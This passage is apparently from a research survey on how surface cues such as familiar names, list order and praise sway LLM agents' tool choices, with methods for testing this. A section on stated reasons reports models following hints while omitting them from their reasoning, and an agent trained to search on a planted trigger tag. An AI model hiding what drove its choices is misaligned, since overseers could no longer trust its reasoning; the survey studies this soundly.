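Consistent guesses aren't a fault in themselves, since many programmers would also guess that a weather tool is called `get_weather`. They become a problem if the agent sticks to them when the real list contains something else. To test this, the researchers made two versions of each tool list. In one, the right tool was the one the model favoured. In the other, they replaced it with an equivalent tool that had a different name and a rewritten description. They counted an error whenever the model called an unsuitable tool or one that wasn't on the list.

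When the right tool was the favourite, errors were rare, however strong the preference. When it wasn't, errors rose steadily with the strength of the preference, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.72 across the models. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the requests with stronger favourites always had more errors.)

In a larger test of about 1,000 requests, replacing the right tool with a differently named equivalent raised the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 22.7% to 50.4% and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 19.4% to 47.5%. The error rates of four stronger recent models rose from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%. Each request stayed the same after the replacement, and the list always contained a tool that could do the job.

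Part of the increase may occur because any replacement for a very conventional tool name will probably be less natural, and so harder for anyone to recognise. Trying several replacement names for each tool, and asking people to choose from the same lists, would show how much of the increase this explains.

A model's preference for a particular tool name is a habit from training. It isn't a surface cue in the usual sense, because the name may appear in neither the request nor the tool list, but it can distort a test of surface cues. If the right tool happens to have the name the model would have written anyway, the agent will appear to have understood the task. Testers can identify the affected items by first running the requests without a tool list.

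Training meant to reduce wrong tool calls can also strengthen an agent's reliance on surface cues. Qi and colleagues tried five published methods on two models. Gorilla, one of the five, lowered the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 22.7% to 13.2% with the original tools but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% after the replacement. The other four methods also reduced errors with the original tools and increased them after the replacement, and all five strengthened the models' existing preferences. A developer who tested only the original tools would have concluded that the agent had become better at choosing, although it had probably also become better at guessing familiar names.

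### Cue conflict in image recognition

Removing a feature leaves the agent with less information than usual, while a cue conflict keeps all the information but makes two parts of it point to different tools. The agent's choice then shows which part it follows.

The best-known example is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether CNNs recognise objects by shape, as people do, or by texture. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard kind of image recognition network, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to train them. To combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures, the researchers used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another. This produced 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. All four networks tested had classified the original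 pictures correctly, so they could recognise both the cat and the elephant skin when shown each separately.

People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The measure was

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ is the number of images classified by shape and nₜ the number classified by texture. Answers that matched neither didn't count. People's shape bias was 95.9%. That of ResNet-50, a widely used network, was 22.1%, so it usually took the cat for an elephant.

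The preference depended on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on photographs redrawn in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer helped predict the category. This network had a shape bias of 81%.

These images had no correct answer, since a cat with elephant skin is not really either animal, and the researchers told participants so. In a tool test, one tool is normally the right choice because only one provides what the user needs. Counting the agent's choices then measures errors as well as preferences.

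### A language test with right answers

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems relied on word overlap, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. They created examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The shortcut correctly predicts that "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", but it also wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors". In MultiNLI, the dataset the researchers used to train their systems, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so a system would have gained little in training from learning anything more complicated.

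Their test set, HANS, also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut. One is to treat a sentence as implying any unbroken string of its words, but "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not imply "The lawyer danced". The other is to treat a sentence as implying every complete clause inside it, which fails for sentences that begin with "if". For each of the three shortcuts, HANS has 5,000 sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one.

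The researchers tested four systems, including BERT. All four were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, they mostly scored below 10%, although random guessing would have scored 50%. The pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer are also necessary, because they expose a system that always answers "no".

McCoy and colleagues also tried to rule out other reasons for failure. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination, so that a system couldn't reject a sentence as implausible, and avoided verbs that were rare in the training data. Their results for each sentence pattern showed a difference that an average would have hidden. BERT scored 39% on one pattern with misleading word overlap and 0% on another, where the second sentence swapped the subject and object.

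The same design can be used for tools. To test word overlap, the right tool would share the most words with the request in half of the items, and a wrong tool would share the most in the other half. An agent that chooses tools by matching words would do well on the first half and badly on the second, while an agent that always avoids the tool with the most overlap would do the opposite.

### Four faults in the image test

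The image test later proved less reliable than it had seemed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes several faults in it, most of which have a counterpart in tests of tool selection.

The shape and texture cues weren't fully separated. The program that combined the pictures separated shape from texture in a way that didn't match what people mean by those words, and some textures still contained recognisable outlines. Networks' success with the texture cues was correlated with their success on pictures that contained only shapes, which shouldn't happen if the texture images carried no information about shape.

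The cues also differed in strength. In an image that combined the shape of a keyboard with the skin of an elephant, the keyboard was unrecognisable, so a network that classifies the image as an elephant shows little about whether it relies more on texture than on shape.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already shown that removing a surface cue can greatly change which feature a network seems to prefer. In the original images, the texture covered the background as well as the object. They gradually faded the background to white, leaving the texture only inside the object's outline. They also used a different measure, which was whether a network treated an image as more similar to another with the same shape or to one with the same texture. With the full background, ResNet-50 chose shape in only about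 2% of trials. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and several other networks chose it in 70% to 80% of trials. Because the networks hadn't changed, a score from the original images alone can't be taken as a fixed preference.

A third fault is that the formula for shape bias ignores images in which the network recognises neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose one network recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while another recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, but the first recognises neither in nine images out of ten. A network's shape bias can also rise only because it has become worse at recognising textures.

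The test also restricted the possible answers. If the scoring considers only cats and dogs, a network whose first choice for an image is "rabbit" and second is "cat" gets credit for recognising a cat. Kim and colleagues report that, across many networks, average accuracy on the original images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when every category counted, but 20% and 30% with the restricted list. Putting those averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with every category and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

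In a tool test, these faults would look like this:

| Fault | Example with tools | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The cues leak into each other | A word added to a tool's name as a surface cue also suggests what the tool does | Check that people learn nothing about suitability from the cue alone |
| One cue is much stronger | Loud praise competes with a limitation hidden in a long description | Measure each influence separately, then vary its strength |
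| The ratio hides weak performance | An agent rarely calls either tool, but the score covers only the runs in which it does | Report each outcome as a share of all runs |
| The answers are restricted | The agent has to call one of two tools | Let it call any tool, call none or ask the user a question |

To meet the third requirement, the tester would report three rates instead of one ratio: how often the agent picks the suitable tool, how often it picks the tool with the cue, and how often it does something else. An agent with rates of 8%, 2% and 90% has the same 4-to-1 ratio of suitable to cued choices as one with 80%, 20% and 0%, but it needs a different remedy.

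Equal strength is harder to achieve with tools than with pictures, because praise and a missing feature have no obvious common unit. But the tester doesn't need equal strength and can instead vary one of them in steps, as in the experiment with fading backgrounds, and record when the agent's choice changes. For example, the tester could state a tool's limitation in the first sentence of its description, then in the last, and then only in the description of a parameter.

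Kim and colleagues fixed the image test by choosing objects that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, or mainly by texture, such as strawberries. They made clean images of each cue and confirmed that people could recognise them. They also measured a network's sensitivity to shape and to texture separately, using its ranking of all the possible categories. A tool test can likewise check that the agent picks the suitable tool when there is no misleading cue. If it doesn't, we can learn little about the cue's effect from a failure in the conflict version.

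### Canary tools

The planted unit converter described earlier is a canary tool, an unsuitable tool that reveals a particular kind of mistake when an agent calls it. Anand and Chattaraj took 12 real tools for weather, mathematics, files, web search and databases, and made six canaries from each by changing it in a different way each time.

The table shows how often agents called each type when it was on the list. The "hosted" models are six larger ones that companies run as online services, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

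| Canary type | How it differs from the real tool | Hosted models (average) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | The description inflates its powers | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Prerequisite blindness | It needs a login that the description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Granularity trap | It handles only one fixed case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
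| Semantic decoy | It has a reworded name, and the description states that its data is cached (stored earlier) | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Temporal decoy | It carries an old date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Parameter trap | It requires an access key that the agent doesn't have | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

The eight models attempted 120 tasks, three times each, with the tools in a different order each time. In the main condition, the only canaries in the tool list were of the types the researchers had assigned to that task. They measured susceptibility as the share of an agent's tool calls that went to canaries, averaged over the tasks. An agent that called a canary once and then the right tool once would score 0.5 on that task. They measured recovery as the share of runs with a canary call in which the agent later called a correct tool.

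| Model | Susceptibility | Runs with a canary call, out of 360 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.010 | 11 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034 | 34 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.041 | 25 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.049 | 41 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.178 | 110 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.291 | 144 | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.311 | 155 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.378 | 162 | 18% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best and the small Llama model did worst, but the ranking doesn't simply follow capability, since GPT-4.1 called canaries more often than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Adding the canaries lowered GPT-5.2's task completion rate by 11 percentage points but didn't significantly change either Claude model's rate.

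Agents can often still complete a task after a wrong first call, so recovery matters. Across all runs with a canary call, agents completed 52% of tasks when they later switched to a correct tool and 16% when they didn't. Some of that gap is probably due to differences between models, since stronger models recover more often and also complete more tasks in general. Comparing recovered and unrecovered runs of the same model on the same task would give a better estimate of how much switching helps.

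### Which canaries are cue conflicts

A cue conflict needs a surface cue that favours the wrong tool over the right one, and enough information in the metadata for a careful reader to reject the wrong tool. The copy-recipient test in the previous section met both conditions, with list order as the cue, and the agents followed the request every time. None of the six canary types clearly meets both conditions.

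Semantic decoys, temporal decoys and parameter traps come close to setting surface cues against the right tool. Each has a stated fault, so calling one is a real mistake. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B called `news_search_2023` when asked for the latest news of a climate summit. But nothing about that name makes it more attractive than `news_search`, which shares just as many words with the request. These canaries test whether an agent avoids a tool with a stated fault, not whether a surface cue can outweigh that fault. The hosted models rarely made this mistake, with call rates of about 2% or less.

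A tester could add to these canaries a cue that favors the wrong tool, by giving the tool with old data a name that matches the request more closely, such as `climate_summit_news_2023`. Comparing the number of errors in this version and the plain one would show how many extra errors the matching words cause.

Granularity traps sometimes have such a cue already. Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a five-day forecast for Mumbai and called `get_forecast_mumbai` instead of the general `get_forecast`. The canary's name shares an extra word, "Mumbai", with the request. But it also sounds like a reasonable tool for the task, so it's debatable whether this was a mistake unless the description made clear that the tool couldn't cover five days. The same tool would be plainly wrong for Delhi, but then its name would no longer match the request.

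Prerequisite blindness is different because the agent can't know about the login requirement until the call returns an error message. The description omits the requirement, though the metadata hints at it by presenting these canaries as tools for private resources. GPT-4.1 called one named `private_read_file` to read an ordinary local file, when a cautious agent might have preferred the simpler tool. But choosing the canary doesn't show that the agent ignored a stated requirement, so recovery after the error is a fairer measure for this type than the first choice.

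Capability mirages cause most of the hosted models' mistakes and are also the hardest to interpret. The standard wording is "ADVANCED: solves the hardest cases with research-grade accuracy". Anand and Chattaraj regard these words as a warning that the tool is more than the task needs, but the same words attract the agent. Nothing in them implies that the tool can't convert miles to kilometres, so an agent that believes them has no reason to expect a worse result. Choosing this tool shows that praise affects the agent, as the experiments with identical tools did, but it doesn't show that praise can make an agent ignore a fault.

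### Softer wording

Low rates of canary calls could mean that an agent understands what a tool does, or only that it has learned to avoid suspicious phrases. To tell these apart, Anand and Chattaraj reworded the telltale phrases in three of the canary types and reran the main condition. For example, a claim of research-grade accuracy became "optimized variant with extended precision". If the models had been avoiding obvious phrases, they should have called the reworded canaries more often.

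Softening the wording did not raise the average susceptibility of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, which was 0.079 with the original wording and 0.075 with the softer one. This is good evidence that the models weren't relying on particular phrases to spot the canaries that state a fault. The evidence is weaker for capability mirages, because softening the boast reduces both its appeal and the warning it gives, and the two effects could cancel out. The appeal seems to have mattered more for GPT-4.1, whose call rate for capability mirages fell from 57.9% to 49.2%. Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that their control doesn't fully separate the two effects.

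A clearer test would state the tool's praise and its limitation in separate phrases. For a request to convert miles, the tester could describe a tool as having research-grade accuracy but accepting only metric units, then remove the praise and keep the limitation. If the agent wrongly chooses the tool more often with the praise than without it, the praise has outweighed a stated limitation.

In another condition, every list contained all six canary types. GPT-4.1's call rate for capability mirages was 28.6%, half its rate in the main condition. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a more crowded list makes capable models read more carefully. However, the two rates cover different tasks. The main condition included capability mirages only in the tasks assigned to them, while the crowded one included them in all 120 tasks, and they may be less tempting in the added ones. Some other canaries are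 also no longer faulty in the crowded condition. For example, an outdated unit converter would still convert miles correctly. Qwen3-8B's susceptibility instead rose from 0.291 to 0.715, as it called canaries repeatedly.

### Distractors graded by similarity

Canaries differ from each other in kind, so they can't be used to test whether agents make more mistakes as wrong tools look more like the right one. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 7,699 mathematics problems and 12,369 small tools made from the steps of worked solutions. Each problem has its own intended tools, to which the researchers add distractors (tools made for other problems) at five levels of similarity to the intended ones.

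The table shows retention, the share of problems that a model solved with only the intended tools and still solved after the researchers added distractors.

| Level | Source of the distractors | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other branches of mathematics | 90.0% | 66.1% | 94.3% |
| 2 | Any branch | 89.6% | 67.7% | 94.8% |
| 3 | The same branch | 89.4% | 66.8% | 90.3% |
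| 4 | Names and descriptions with the most similar embeddings | 90.8% | 77.2% | 89.6% |
| 5 | Most mathematical keywords in common, with embeddings to break ties | 89.6% | 73.0% | 86.9% |

Similar wording did not reliably mislead the models. Retention fell from level 1 to level 5 only for Qwen2.5-7B. It barely changed for GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3 8B did better with the more similar distractors.

One likely reason is that a similar tool is often useful. When Choi and colleagues removed the intended tools and left only distractors, some models found ways to use them. For example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked to add multiples of two complex numbers. It treated each number as a pair of coordinates and got the right answer with a tool for adding vectors. Tools at levels 4 and 5 are probably more likely to work as substitutes, which would offset any harm from confusion. To create a true cue conflict, the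 tester has to confirm that the similar-looking tool can't do the job.

Retention also overstates the damage from distractors, because it counts losses but not gains. With five level 3 distractors, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 60.6%, slightly above the 59.6% it had with the intended tools alone. Since its retention at that level was only about 90%, it must have solved a good number of problems it had failed before. Running the original list twice would show how much retention falls by chance.

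The levels have another limit as a test of word matching. Choi and colleagues chose level 5 distractors for the keywords they share with the intended tools, not with the problem, so a distractor can resemble the right tool without matching the user's request any better than the right tool does. The levels also can't separate similar wording from similar function, which is a problem with embeddings in general.

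For stronger models, accuracy is a poor measure of tool selection, because they can solve most of the problems without tools. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 all scored about 98% or 99%, whether they had the intended tools, a mixture or only distractors. How often they called a tool is more informative. Claude 4.6 called one on 65.6% of problems when it had only the intended tools, 67.8% when the list also contained five distractors from the same branch of mathematics, and 15.2% when only the distractors remained. Llama 3 8B called a tool on 92.9% of problems when it had only distractors, slightly more often than with the intended tools, and got 8.7% of those problems right. Claude 4.6 evidently responded to whether the list contained a useful tool, while Llama 3 8B called tools almost regardless.

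## What the model's internal states and stated reasons add

Behaviour alone can't always show why an agent chose a tool, because no test covers every cue that could matter. Researchers can also examine what a model computes before it writes a tool call, or read the reasons it gives.

### Tool vectors

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that holds the result of the computation so far. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes a tool's name. Their method has three steps:

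1. For each tool, run two or three requests that should lead to it through the model and average their hidden states. The average is the tool vector.
2. To predict the tool for a new request, compare its hidden state with every tool vector and pick the closest. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
3. To steer the model from tool a to tool b, subtract a's vector from b's and add a scaled copy of the difference to the request's hidden state.

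In symbols, where h is the hidden state, v is a tool vector and α sets the strength (0.7 in the main test), the third step is

h ← h + α(v_b − v_a).

As an invented example, suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands. The vector for `get_exchange_rate` is (5, 1), the vector for `convert_measurements` is (1, 4), and a new request has the hidden state (4, 2).

| Hidden state | Similarity to `get_exchange_rate` | Similarity to `convert_measurements` |
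|---|---|---|
| Before steering: (4, 2) | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| After steering: (1.2, 4.1) | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The difference between the vectors is (−4, 3), and 0.7 times that is (−2.8, 2.1). Adding this scaled difference to the hidden state moves the request from the first tool to the second.

The main test used eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and covered all 210 ways of steering from one of 15 tools to another. Depending on the model, steering produced the target tool's name in 56% to 78% of cases, compared with at most 1% without steering. Random vectors of the same length, tested on three of the models, switched at most three of the 210 pairs per model.

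Most of the failures come from how the tools were named. The researchers steered only once, at the last layer, which changes only the first token of the reply. Four tool names started with `get`, so this method couldn't switch a request from `get_weather` to `get_news`, for example. At most 165 of the 210 switches were possible, and the models made 72% to 99% of those.

Most of the target tools didn't suit the request, so a successful switch didn't mean the model had made a better choice. The switch rate measures how well the researchers could control which tool the model named.

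That control might come simply from raising the score of the target's name, which would reveal little about how the model chooses. This seems to happen at the last layer, where at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched after Wu, Wang and colleagues removed the part of the steering vector that raises the name's score. But at the middle layers where steering had its largest advantage over raising the score, 92% to 100% of the switches still occurred after the removal. The vectors therefore capture something that influences the choice before the model turns it into a name.

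### The text-only control

Like embeddings, tool vectors could reflect the meaning of the requests, the words they share, or both. Steering still worked with vectors built from paraphrased requests, so it doesn't depend on exact wording. But paraphrases can share key words such as "rate", so this result doesn't rule out word matching.

A control in the same study makes the predictions harder to interpret. The researchers gave only the requests to a text encoder, a small program that turns text into an embedding. On requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, predictions from the encoder's embeddings matched the labelled tool 87% of the time, compared with 58% to 76% for predictions from three models' hidden states, on partly different samples. On a second benchmark, where the candidate tools were similar, the figures were 75% for the encoder and 43% to 77% for the hidden states.

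A model's hidden state may contain enough information to identify the right tool simply because it records what the request is about. So if a program can find the right tool from the request alone, finding it in the hidden state doesn't show that the model is choosing by meaning, or even choosing at all. One untuned version of Gemma 3 4B wrote the right tool's name for only 6% of requests on the second benchmark, yet the tool could be identified from its hidden states for 47%.

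Wu, Wang and colleagues shuffled the tool list to separate the topic of a request from the model's choice. This sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. In those cases, a predictor that uses only the request and the set of tools will match each of the two answers equally often. A hidden state that reflects the choice should match the answer given under the same tool order more often than the other answer.

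| Model | Matches the answer under the same order | Matches the answer under the other order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 172 | 75 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 80 |

Only Gemma passed the test the researchers had fixed in advance. Its last-layer hidden state therefore contains information about the choice beyond the request's topic. But the order of the list changed the answer, so this information includes the effect of a surface cue.

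Tool vectors also gave some warning of mistakes, since calls were more likely to be wrong when a request was almost equally close to two tool vectors. This warning had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on three models. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

These figures rest on only 10 to 19 errors per model, and most of the signal came from a quirk of the benchmark. Nearly all the errors were in tool lists where at least two tools had example requests. Predicting errors from that fact alone, without any information from the model, gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the tool vectors scored 0.51 to 0.63, so they predicted failed calls weakly at best.

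### Attention to the right tool

As a model processes each token, its attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the result. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) added up the weights on each tool's definition to see whether models pick the wrong tool because they overlook the right one.

Three models attempted 300 tasks each from the Berkeley benchmark and chose the wrong tool 198 times. In 80% of these failures, the model gave the right tool more attention than any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. Chen concludes that the models usually found the right tool but went wrong later, when turning this information into a choice.

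To test this, Chen tried to fix the failures by changing either the prompt or the model's computation. The last column of the table shows how many of the 702 correct choices each change made incorrect.

| Change | Failures repaired | Correct choices spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| List the right tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| List the right tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Raise the output score of its name | 59.1% | 0.0% |
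| Steer the hidden state towards it | 90.9% | 1.9% |
| Increase attention to its definition | 90.9% | 2.7% |

Listing the right tool first didn't help overall. It repaired about 36 failures and spoiled about 36 correct choices.

The large difference between the prompt changes and the internal ones is weaker evidence for Chen's conclusion than it looks. Every method in the table requires knowing the right tool in advance, but the internal changes push the model directly towards that tool, while listing it first only makes it more prominent. A prompt that tells the model which tool to call would be a closer comparison, and it might also repair most failures.

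The same attention change can also steer the model toward a wrong tool. In a separate test with invented tasks, increasing attention to an unsuitable tool lowered the right tool's probability to 2%. So attention can control a choice, but correcting a choice this way doesn't show that the model had a good reason to pick the right tool and failed to act on it.

High attention to a tool's definition doesn't explain why the model chose that tool, because it doesn't show how the model uses the information. A model might attend to `get_exchange_rate` because it has understood the request, because the definition repeats the word "rate" from the request, or because it is comparing the tool with another one. To tell these apart, a tester could vary the shared words and the tool's function separately and measure which change affects attention.

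Chen also tried a method that doesn't require knowing the right tool in advance. When the model was unsure, a program picked whichever of the model's top three candidates received the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%, so the attention weights carried useful information about the right tool.

But the way the models answered probably caused many of the failures. A program scored each available tool name by the probability the model gave it and picked the highest. When the same models wrote their own calls, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time, which leaves about 64 failures in 900 attempts. So at least two thirds of the 198 failures came from tasks that the models got right in their usual format. The study is better evidence about mistakes under this scoring method than about mistakes by ordinary agents.

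### Whether a tool is needed

Before choosing between tools, an agent has to decide whether to use one at all. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested whether a model's hidden states contain the information for this decision. Six models attempted each task without tools, and the researchers labelled a tool as needed if the model failed. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, on 900 tasks. It predicted the labels on 2,250 new tasks with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

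The researchers guided Qwen3-4B's tool calls using either the probe or the model's own answer about whether it could do the task without a tool. The probe gave higher accuracy, 90.4% compared with 87.1%, with about 0.76 calls per task in both cases.

The title's claim that agents "already know" goes further than this evidence. A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. The probe might also rely on surface signs of difficulty. Easy arithmetic tasks had sums such as 20 + 20, while hard ones had numbers in the trillions, so a program that counted digits could predict many of the labels.

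Two results suggest that the probe used more than the benchmark's difficulty levels. It scored at least 0.83 when the researchers tested it separately on easy, medium and hard tasks. A probe trained on this benchmark also worked on six sets of ordinary questions that call for web searches, though less well, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80. But the researchers acknowledge they haven't ruled out surface cues. A text encoder given only the request would be a useful control here too.

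Using the probe to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool" reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) raised or lowered how often a model called tools by changing the model's hidden state along a single direction. Neither result shows which features of a request normally influence the decision to call a tool.

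### Predicting the effect of an edit

An explanation of a choice should help someone predict what would change it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to internal evidence in *Would this change your answer?* They first collected surprising behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

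Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that translate hidden states into words or lists of concepts. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. A tester who looks inside an agent could face the same problem. The hidden state might contain signs of both "currency" and "first in the list" without showing which one determined the choice.

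This negative result covers only tools that read hidden states. The researchers excluded methods that alter hidden states, such as steering, because using them is close to running the experiment whose result the model was supposed to predict. When a tester can edit the prompt and rerun the agent, doing so is usually a more direct way to identify a cause.

### Stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester could read this reasoning to find out why a model chose a tool if it included everything that influenced the choice.

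*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's stated reasons often leave out what influenced its answer. The usual test adds a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and compares the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. The models in the study often followed such hints and gave other reasons for their answers.

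Those models came before today's reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated this kind of test on the newer models. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Later results are more varied. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open models. The private reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but in most of those cases, the answer shown to the user left it out. In 11.8% of cases, neither mentioned it. The studies used different models and hints and may have counted different things as a mention, so the gap between 20% and 88% doesn't prove that models have become more honest.

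What counts as a mention matters a great deal. A model can note that a user is politically conservative and then slant its answer without ever stating that it decided to. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, therefore looked for a stated decision to adapt the answer. They calculated

unstated influence = F × (1 − V),

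where F is the share of answers that follow the cue and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision. If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state it, the unstated influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

One study tested 15 open models from eight families. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's emails. The cue either stated the user's preference or left the model to infer it. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant fact reduced the difference between user messages and tool outputs in seven models but increased it in four.

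Models may also have no special access to the causes of their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of two models to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and also trained it on the same kind of data about the other model. Each model's predictions about the other were as accurate as the other's predictions about itself. The models had evidently learned from the data, and there was no sign that they could also draw on their internal states.

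A model's hidden states can reveal an influence that its stated reasoning leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes applied after the reasoning were better at predicting whether a model had used a hint than a monitor that read the reasoning. Such a probe must be trained on known examples of the influence, so it helps little with a cue that nobody has thought of.

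### Stated reasons for choosing a tool

The hint test would be easy to adapt to tools. The tester would add a surface cue, check whether the agent's choice of tool changes, and see whether its reasoning mentions the cue. No published study seems to have done this. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to search the web when it saw an irrelevant tag, but they measured tool calls and accuracy, not the reasons the agent gave. Gema and colleagues studied information that arrived through a tool, but they wrote the tool call themselves, so the models never chose a tool.

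The agent with the planted `WEB_INDEX` cue would be a good subject for testing stated reasons. On school-level maths problems, the cue raised its search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. If the cue never prevents a search, it caused about 98% of the searches made with the cue present, so nearly every explanation that left it out would be incomplete. Individual explanations are harder to judge when the effect is weaker. If a cue raises a tool's use from 50% to 60%, then under the same assumption it causes only one in six of the calls, and most explanations could correctly leave it out.

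Agents might mention cues even less often when choosing tools than when answering questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Picking one of five similar tools usually takes little reasoning, so the written reasoning may have little influence on the choice. List order is also a cue that the prompt doesn't state in words, and models stated their decisions less often when they had to infer a preference. Both points are guesses that still need to be tested on tool choices.

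An agent can also give a sound reason for one choice and then make another. Wang (2026) examined reasoning and choice separately in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, a study of agents playing poker, where a program could calculate the right action for every decision. In about a third of Claude Haiku's interpretable errors, the agent restated its rule and estimated the inputs correctly but drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule, almost always one that was too cautious. Telling the agent to apply its rule mechanically reduced such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Similarly, an agent could write that it needs today's exchange rate and then choose the tool for monthly averages. A tester who checked only whether the reason was relevant would miss the mistake.

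Stated reasons can still suggest what to test. If an agent says it chose `advanced_convert_units` for its accuracy, the tester can delete the accuracy claim from the tool's description and run the task again. If the agent chooses the tool just as often, the claim wasn't necessary for the choice.

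## A worked test, from the items to the verdict

This section works through a small test that combines the methods described so far. The test data are invented, and the results of real studies appear beside them under their authors' names.

The agent has the four tools listed in the first section. Two of them are easy to confuse. `get_exchange_rate` gives the latest rate, and `get_rate_history` gives a past month's average. The tester wants to know whether the agent chooses between them by what the user needs or by stray words that match a tool's name.

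### Two tasks crossed with two cues

The tester writes 100 items, each about a different pair of currencies. Every item comes with two tasks:

- Task A, such as "How many yen does one Swiss franc buy today?", needs `get_exchange_rate` (tool A).
- Task B, such as "How many yen did one Swiss franc buy on average in March?", needs `get_rate_history` (tool B).

The tester then adds a sentence that shares a word with one tool's name. "It's for our exchange student" matches tool A's name (cue A), and "It's for our history student" matches tool B's (cue B). Neither sentence changes what the user needs. To make sure, the tester shows people the added sentence alone and checks that they can't guess which figure the user wants.

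Each task appears with each cue, which makes this a crossed design. Suppose the agent always picks one of the two tools, and picks tool A at these rates:

| | Cue A | Cue B | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 96% | 78% | 18 points |
| Task B | 24% | 5% | 19 points |
| Task effect | 72 points | 73 points | |

Averaging over the rows and columns gives one figure for each:

task effect = [(96 − 24) + (78 − 5)] / 2 = 72.5 points

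cue effect = [(96 − 78) + (24 − 5)] / 2 = 18.5 points.

The agent picks the wrong tool 4% or 5% of the time when the cue agrees with the task and 22% or 24% of the time when it doesn't, about five times as often. Reporting only the task effect would hide this difference and make the agent look dependable. An ordinary benchmark in which the words usually match the right tool would also hide it, because the agent would score about 95%.

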